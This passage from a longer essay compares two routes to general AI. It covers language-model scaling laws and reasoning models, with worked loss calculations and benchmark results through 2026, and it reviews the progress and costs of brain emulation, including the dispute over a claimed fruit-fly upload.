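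Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, also wanted to start from the brain. In *On Intelligence* (Hawkins and Blakeslee, 2004), he wrote that he wanted to understand it in "nuts and bolts" engineering detail and then build intelligent machines. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he thought AI theorists were misguided to concentrate on the limits of computing power instead of the nature of thought. His theory was about the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which Macmillan's summary of the book describes as a memory system that stores sequences of events and uses them to predict what will happen next. Hawkins also thought that the whole neocortex might run on one common algorithm, in which case researchers would have to discover only that algorithm.

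Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, made a more practical argument. In August 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind with Legg, he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint", according to The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He wanted to find the brain's algorithms, which programmers could then implement quite differently in silicon, rather than copy its neurons and synapses. He thought projects that tried to copy them were at least 50 years from general AI. Legg similarly argued in a seminar, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, that neuroscience already offered useful design insights.

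Hassabis also wanted to fill a specific gap in machine learning, which had no good algorithm for getting from perception, such as seeing an image, to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. Brains can do this, so he planned to use brain imaging and recordings from single cells to find out how. He cited HMAX, a vision system he considered the state of the art, from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as an example of what this approach could achieve.

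In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom left open whether machine intelligence would be developed more like flight or like fire. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the first working aeroplanes did not flap their wings, whereas people first mastered fire by copying natural fires. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher commenting in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, thought there was a continuum between taking useful principles from brains and copying brains in detail.

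In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared what different routes to general AI required. With enough progress in computing hardware and AI research, it seemed possible to build AI from scratch without any neuroscience, but nobody knew how much progress that would take.

### Training a network to predict text

The systems that have come closest to general AI learn mainly from a simple exercise. Engineers collect a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a passage and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The computer then looks up the token that really did come next and calculates the loss,

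loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If the network gave it 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it gave it 1%, the loss is 4.61. Training by backpropagation then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, to reduce the loss slightly. The computer repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

Training strengthens whatever internal processing lowers the loss, so a network can learn grammar, geography and arithmetic without anyone programming them in. A network that has stored some geography will be better at predicting the next word after "The Seine flows through the city of", and one that can add will be better at predicting the end of a sum. Training networks to predict text turned out to be a way across Hassabis's gap, because people had already written down much of their abstract knowledge.

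Hawkins was right that a system could do a great deal by learning to predict what comes next, but he mistakenly treated computing power as a distraction. Engineers did not need his theory of the neocortex to build one.

### From photographs to GPT-3

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was early evidence for this approach. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained its 60 million parameters on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five or six days, using two graphics cards made for video games. Most of the method dated from the 1980s, and the big changes since then were in the amount of data and computing power. Networks that learned their own visual features soon outperformed HMAX, which followed the known layout of the visual system more closely.

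Language took longer. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network in which each token can draw directly on others in the passage. It can process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained on about 8 million web pages. It could write passable paragraphs and translate a little, though it hadn't been trained specifically to translate. That September, *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) said that AI systems lacked key features of biological intelligence and that it was an open question whether researchers could overcome this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more impressed, writing on his blog in October 2019 that a decade earlier it had been "far from obvious" that known methods would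 work so well merely by using faster computers and bigger datasets. One of his examples was a program that could beat any human at Go without having learned from human games.

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power. Some of these trends held over a ten-million-fold range. The network's exact shape mattered little by comparison. With plenty of text, the loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.84.

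The 16% reduction for a network ten times as large was small but predictable. That May, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training.

### The scaling formula

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more text. They trained more than 400 networks and fitted this formula:

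L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token on text the network has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict writing perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite network, where A sets its size and a sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows. B and b do the same for the extra loss from a finite amount of training text. DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

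The team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives

406.4 ÷ (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 means that the network typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−1.94, or about 14%. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about the same amount of computing. Gopher's predicted loss is 1.99, so Chinchilla, the smaller model, should perform better. It did on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5% and Gopher scored 60%.

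Later researchers corrected both papers. Kaplan's group recommended spending most of any extra computing on larger networks, while DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement to how Kaplan's group had counted the computing in the network's last layer and to training settings that disadvantaged small networks.

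DeepMind's recommendation held up better than its formula. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data from one of DeepMind's graphs and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. Their own estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The two sets of estimates rank the models in the same order:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, DeepMind's estimates | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates |
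|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The correction matters more for the future because it leaves about a third less room for improvement by adding parameters and text. It puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.16 above the lowest possible, compared with 0.25 by DeepMind's figures.

### How far prediction error tracks ability

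Sandberg and Bostrom complained in 2008 that AI, unlike emulation, had no clear measure of its distance from success. The scaling laws partly addressed this complaint. A company could train a series of small networks, fit a curve to the results and estimate how well a huge network would predict text before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing.

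But no value of the loss corresponds to human-level intelligence, because E depends on how unpredictable text is, not on how clever people are. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that human volunteers were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, though those models could not do the volunteers' jobs. So although the loss measures progress well, it is a poor guide to how much further there is to go.

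Individual abilities can also improve much less smoothly than the loss. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while a 13-billion-parameter version trained in the same way got fewer than 10% right. This is partly because a sum is either right or wrong. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^10. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance goes from 0.1% to 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) showed that many apparently sudden jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit. Partial credit is useful for forecasting, but people who need the sum still need all of it to be right.

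Models with a lower loss have generally done better on a wide range of tests, including many that nobody had in mind during training. This is good evidence that predicting text builds broad ability, but it does not show that the trend will continue all the way to human-level work.

### Learning from rewards and reasoning for longer

Developers have since stopped relying on prediction alone. ChatGPT, released in 2022, was also trained by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters preferred. OpenAI made a bigger change in September 2024 with o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time for each answer. On AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems.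 o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published more of the method in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model tried many solutions to each problem and got a reward mainly for reaching the correct final answer. Nobody showed it examples of good reasoning during this stage, yet its score on AIME rose from about 16% to 71%.

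Sceptics had argued that a system trained on human text could only imitate it. Reinforcement learning is a partial answer, because a model can find solutions that are not in its training text as long as there is a way to check them. It works less well for tasks with no quick check, such as judging whether a research question is worth asking. To train models this way, developers did not need a new discovery about how human brains reason.

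### What AI took from neuroscience

In October 2023, Poggio chaired a discussion at MIT between several people who had helped to settle the question, including Hassabis, Hinton and Sutskever. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines hosted it and published the transcript (CBMM 2023). Hinton thought neuroscience had made a huge contribution. He said it is not very plausible at first that a big network of simple units could learn complicated things by changing the strengths of its connections, and that people explored the idea only because brains do it.

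He also described smaller ideas taken from the brain. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was inspired by neurons that sometimes fail to fire. Hinton started using a unit that outputs zero unless its input is positive after two colleagues told him that his previous choice was a poor model of a neuron. AlexNet used both. Hassabis also cited reinforcement learning and memory replay, in which a system stores past experiences and trains on them again.

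Most of these ideas from neuroscience are old, however. The artificial neuron dates from 1943, and the experiments on cats' vision that inspired AlexNet's type of network took place around 1960. Kurzweil and Hassabis expected AI to need principles that neuroscientists had not yet discovered. In 2014, Bostrom listed neural networks, learning from reward and hierarchical processing as principles that were already known. Those three now look close to sufficient, at least with backpropagation, which many neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in a similar form.

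Hassabis told the panel that he had changed his mind four or five years earlier, when the scaling laws seemed to be holding. He would once have argued that a system needed a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts, but he now said "there is this other way to do it". He compared the text on the internet to coal and oil. Without those fuels, people would have had to jump straight to nuclear or solar power, and the Industrial Revolution would have been much harder. The comparison is also the best defence of his earlier view, because without a huge store of digital text, AI might well have needed the brain's ability to learn from much less.

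For 50 years Hinton had believed that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he no longer really did. Digital networks can exist in many identical copies, and he thought they could pack far more knowledge into fewer connections than brains do. He also disputed the usual claim that people learn from less data. He said this claim compares an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and that the difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and a trained language model both learn a new task. Still, the undergraduate needed far fewer words to get to that point. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions.

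Another panellist, the hedge-fund founder David Siegel, noted that researchers can inspect every number inside a language model and still struggle to explain what it is doing. If they cannot understand that, he thought, understanding the much more complicated brain will be almost impossible. This suggests that the brain-first route would have been slow. Sutskever thought neuroscience might offer one, two or three more big ideas, but that finding them would require great skill. The field has produced an enormous number of facts, and it is not obvious which matter for intelligence.

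On Bostrom's comparison, AI has so far been more like flight than fire, though it has borrowed some ideas from the brain, as aeroplanes borrowed wings from birds. Kurzweil has kept his predicted date but changed his explanation. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he credited AI's early breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. A longer test would be harder, but GPT-4.5 achieved this while scientists were still nowhere near understanding every region of the brain, which Kurzweil had expected them to do by 2025.

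### Results in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of generality because it gives a system little chance to rely on knowledge from its training. The system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test:

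| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

The first score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The second suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of earlier events. In 2023 Hassabis named memory as an area where ideas from neuroscience might still help, but OpenAI's engineers seem to have handled it here with ordinary software. The Foundation does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

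METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software, and few employers would accept a 50% failure rate.

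AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

AI is still weak at open-ended research. At the MIT discussion in 2023, the computer-vision researcher Pietro Perona said that no machine came close to even a "lousy biologist" at planning and interpreting an experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

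### The case that language models will not be enough

Yann LeCun, who developed early image-recognition networks and led AI research at Meta for years, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to a September 2026 article in the French magazine Alliancy. One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. Even if e is 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be correct. But this assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often correct their errors, and they could not complete tasks that take people hours without doing so.

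LeCun's better argument is that text leaves out things a young child learns long before learning to read, such as how objects move and what happens when you push them. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of what will happen next. Perona made the related point that correlations are enough for prediction, but a machine that acts on the world has to understand causes, and for that it must be able to experiment.

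The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out just before some of the field's fastest progress. His complaint that language models confidently state falsehoods has held up better. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was a general intelligence. He can also point out that a model paired with a separate program that checks its proofs is already a kind of hybrid.

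LeCun and Marcus could both be right without anyone having to understand the brain, since engineers could invent the missing parts themselves. NeuroAI researchers are closer to the old expectation, because they want to build AI on new findings about the brain. Zador and colleagues (2023), including Hawkins and LeCun, argued in the NeuroAI manifesto, *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on perception and movement and added language only recently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, far less than the data centres behind large models. The manifesto proposed an "embodied Turing test" that would compare an artificial animal's behaviour with a real one's.

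Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the most detailed case for brain-like AI. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. One includes the neocortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The other includes the brainstem and hypothalamus and supplies inborn drives and rewards. He thinks researchers mainly need the first system's learning algorithm to match human ability, and that this algorithm would be much simpler than a full account of the brain. He points out that humans invented language, science and technology without any existing text to learn from, and he doubts that language models could do anything similar. He expects a different kind of AI to overtake them, possibly with much less computing power. However, people have been looking for this learning algorithm since before Hawkins wrote his book,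 and nobody has shown that they have found it.

Byrnes and the NeuroAI researchers would have a strong case if language models stopped improving at some economically important ability, such as learning a new job over several months, even after several more generations of larger models. The case would also require a learning method discovered in the brain to remove the obstacle. It would be even clearer if a brain-like system started with no text, had about as much experience as a child, and learned to speak and then to do skilled work. If a system built on LeCun's or Marcus's ideas succeeded first, language models would have fallen short, but the brain would still not have been necessary as a guide. A robot that moves as well as a squirrel would support NeuroAI's claims about bodies but leave open whether office work or mathematics requires a body.

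These results would also have to come soon to affect the order of arrival. If language models and their successors learn to do most intellectual work first, brain-like AI will have come second, even if it later proves cheaper and better.

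## How far brain emulation has come since 2008

Brain emulation also advanced while language models were improving. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap and found large gains in mapping brains, recording their activity and simulating them. It also rated simulations of animals on ten features, and no simulation scored highly on all of them.

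### The roadmap's milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to have two phases. In the first, researchers would develop the basic methods and find out how much detail an emulation needs. The second would start once they had an automated pipeline that could turn a piece of brain tissue into a working simulation with little human help. They would then mainly apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains.

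| Milestone | What the roadmap required | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete inventory | A database of a nervous system's parts, including the electrical properties of its cells and synapses | Wiring is available for the worm and the adult fruit fly, but most electrical properties are missing |
| Automated pipeline | Scanning, interpreting and simulating a particular piece of tissue without major human intervention | Not reached |
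| Worm | An emulation built from pipeline data | Not reached, though models reproduce a few movements |
| Insect or snail | An emulation that can learn | Not reached, though fly models predict some responses |
| Mouse or rat | An emulation of the whole brain | Not reached; the largest dense map covers 0.2% of a mouse brain |
| Human | An interactive emulation | Not reached; the largest such map covers about a millionth of a brain |

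By these definitions the field is still in its first phase, and nobody knows yet which biological details an emulation can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted researchers to demonstrate that they could work out all the relevant functions of a piece of brain from a scan of its structure, which nobody has done yet.

### Why the worm is still unfinished

The worm *C. elegans* should be the easiest case for brain emulation because it has only 302 neurons. Biologists spent 15 years tracing its cells by hand on printed microscope images to produce the 1986 wiring diagram. Forty years later there is still no validated emulation, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines how a neuron behaves.

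In a simple model, the input to a neuron is

input = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Each s is the activity of a neuron that connects to the receiving neuron. Each w is the strength of that connection, which is positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it. Suppose a neuron responds when its input is above 1, and three active neurons (s = 1) connect to it with strengths of 1, 1 and −0.5. The input is 1.5, so the neuron responds. If the last strength is −1.5 instead, the input is 0.5 and the neuron doesn't respond, even though the wiring diagram is the same.

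Electron microscope images show little of the receptors and ion channels that set a connection's strength and a cell's speed. To measure a cell's electrical behaviour precisely, a researcher has to dissect an immobilised worm and attach an electrode to one neuron at a time. These measurements are incomplete for large parts of the worm's nervous system.

Worm neurons also send signals that the wiring diagram does not show, through small molecules called neuropeptides that spread between cells. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues (2023) switched on individual neurons in the worm's head with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. The 1986 diagram also combined parts of several worms, even though up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same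 age.

Modellers have had to fill these gaps with estimates. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, borrowed many electrical values from other species. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, models 136 of the neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body that senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings. They set the connection strengths by having a computer search for values that reproduced recorded brain activity. But different sets of strengths can produce similar activity, so a good match does not prove that the values are the same as the worm's.

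Another approach is to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results continues, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Lack of effort is part of the explanation, as it was for molecular manufacturing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. In 2023 a group of neuroscientists proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. That is a lot of work for one laboratory but little compared with many engineering projects. The worm's history is therefore good evidence that knowing the wiring is not enough to emulate a brain, but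 weaker evidence that the remaining measurements are infeasible.

### Flies, fish and mice

Brain mapping has gone much better. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) maps a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. It puts the number of synaptic connections in a fly at about 10^8, compared with 10^3 to 10^4 in worms and sea squirts, the only species with complete maps until then. Another map, of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

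The fly's wiring has already proved useful for prediction. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the whole brain as a spiking network in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the chemical a neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits others. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the feeding circuit in patterns that roughly matched recordings from real flies. This is some of the best evidence for the idea, central to the roadmap, that a brain's structure can reveal its function. The evidence covers only a few simple behaviours, though, and the model leaves out learning, hormones and hunger.

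Work on the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons, supports the same conclusion. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) traced about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and built a very simple model from the synapse counts. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Several groups have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but people are still correcting the software's tracing.

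Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, a volume that contains about 120,000 neurons. Software detected 523 million synapses in it, but human proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, proofreaders have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells.

### Recording a living brain

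These maps come from dead tissue, which researchers can image for as long as they like, but recordings of neural activity have to come from a living brain. Calcium imaging uses molecules that glow when a neuron is active. It can follow about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, or about a million neurons in a mouse, just over 1% of the total. But it usually takes only 1 to 30 measurements a second, too few to detect individual spikes, the electrical pulses that most neurons use to signal. Electrodes can record spikes, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. A newer method images voltage directly, and in one fish it measured roughly 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second.

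The best brain recordings now capture about a hundred times as much information per second as those of 2008, but no method has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future, because physics limits what instruments can do inside a large living brain. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse will therefore have to infer most of its neurons' behaviour from a map of its brain, using rules learned in smaller animals.

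### What a map would cost

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At those prices, the worm map cost about $5 million, and mapping a fish larva with more than 300 times as many neurons would cost about $10 million. Part of the drop is due to faster microscopes, and much of the rest is due to AI that traces neurons through the images, so deep learning has helped emulation too.

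A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion. At $100 each, the maps would cost

7 × 10^7 × $100 = $7 billion for a mouse

8.6 × 10^10 × $100 = $8.6 trillion for a human.

The mouse figure agrees with an estimate that the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published in 2023. According to Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, Wellcome expected imaging to cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

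Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, argues in the Asimov Press essay that a mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million. He relies on three recent advances. Researchers can use a polymer to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, make each neuron show up in its own colour. And PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google, greatly speeds up proofreading.

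| Estimate | Mouse map | Cost per neuron | Human map at the same cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent zebrafish cost | $7 billion | $100 | $8.6 trillion |
| Wellcome, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | $103–304 | $8.8–26 trillion |
| Schons, 2026 | $100 million | $1.43 | $123 billion |

Schons's figure requires the cost per neuron to fall another seventyfold. Between the worm map of 1986 and the recent fish maps, that cost halved about every five years on average, and at that pace a seventyfold fall would take more than thirty years. Recent progress may have been faster than the average, but the budget also leaves little room for proofreading. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^11 cubic microns. Asimov Press gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so the whole brain would take about 7.4 million hours. If a person has to work alongside the software throughout,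 wages of $14 an hour would exceed the entire budget. The plan therefore probably needs the barcodes to eliminate most of the proofreading, which nobody has yet shown on a whole mammalian brain.

A human map would also cost more than the neuron count suggests, because human brains have more tissue per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images would take up about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 times as much for a human brain. If cost rises in proportion to the data, Schons's figure of $100 million for a mouse becomes $200–280 billion for a human. Schons still thinks it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

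### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (March 2026) claimed that Eon Systems, the San Francisco company he runs, had gone beyond mapping the fly's wiring and connected it to a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system worked, without defining the 91%. The company had combined Shiu's 2024 brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds the system goes through the same loop:

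1. Something happens to the virtual body. For example, dust lands on its antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. Activity spreads through the model's roughly 140,000 neurons.
3. The software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two control steering, another controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
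4. Separate controllers turn those commands into leg and mouthpart movements, which change what the fly senses next.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon used only a few of the more than 1,000 command neurons in a real fly, and its staff chose by hand how those few would affect the body. The company also added a model of the visual system, but called its activity "decorative" because it had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

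The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps in a living fly. The writer thinks a short script that told the body to groom when dusty, feed when it tasted sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* supports the general point by describing a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of a network trained to copy real flies' movements.

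In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team put a network based on the worm's wiring into a simulated fly. They then used reinforcement learning to train another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that a model contains the right brain.

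The experiment differed from Eon's system because Eon set the link between brain and body by hand. Reviewers also noted that the team had not tried the obvious control of replacing the worm's wiring with random connections. Worms wriggle rhythmically, so their wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. The same control would be a good test of Eon's fly. If the fly still found food and groomed itself after someone shuffled its brain's connections, the map of those connections would have contributed very little to its behavior.

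The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a proper test must compare the model's internal activity with a living fly's. Such a test could check, for instance, whether the model has the fly's internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing. The roadmap had suggested a memory test in which researchers train an insect, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembers the training. Eon's model does not meet the roadmap's standard for an insect because it does not include a working model of learning.

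Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he said that the system was not a full copy of a fly and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Eon did connect a brain model based on real wiring to a body that sends signals back, which is useful engineering.

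The publicity has continued with the male fly's map, which programmers have connected to video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer who made the *Beat Saber* version said that it had been overtrained on one song and could not play others.

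### Enough computing power, too little data

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne since 2005, said that a detailed simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, the most expensive attempt at such a simulation, based largely on his vision and with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims, and it shifted towards building tools for other researchers.

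The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared data and computing platform called EBRAINS, and new brain-inspired computers, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a tiny piece of rat cortex. Software generated most of the connections from statistical rules because nobody had traced the real ones. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* called Blue Brain a failure and doubted that adding more biological detail to a model would by itself deepen understanding. That is a fair judgement of the original promise, though the Human Brain Project's atlas and platform remain useful.

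Meanwhile, in 2022, Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, passed 10^18 operations a second, the roadmap's figure for emulating a human brain as a spiking network. Frontier cost about $600 million, while the roadmap's budget was $1 million. About 10,000 of the leading AI chips released that year can together reach the corrected figure of 10^19 in lower-precision arithmetic.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan's resolution was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

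Raw processing speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Memory and the speed at which chips exchange data still limit large simulations, but these limits look manageable for a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. The largest processors they considered hold 288 gigabytes each, so four to seven could store it. Nobody has the mouse brain's wiring diagram, or the connection strengths and neuron response properties that the model would also need.

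Sandberg and Bostrom partly foresaw this. They wrote that the field had no obvious bottlenecks, because its technologies could develop side by side. But they warned that few people had a reason to work on measuring function from brain images or estimating a model's settings automatically, whereas computers would improve without help from emulation. They thought those two neglected areas needed the most support.

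Zanichelli and colleagues propose to measure brain structure and activity together in small animals, learn how structure determines activity, and then apply what they learn to mammals. An early test should come from one zebrafish larva. Researchers recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and they are now mapping the same fish's brain. If a model built from that map predicts the recorded activity much better than a model built without it, researchers will be able to start estimating the activity they cannot record in a mouse.

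## Whether scalable inputs predict which technology arrives first

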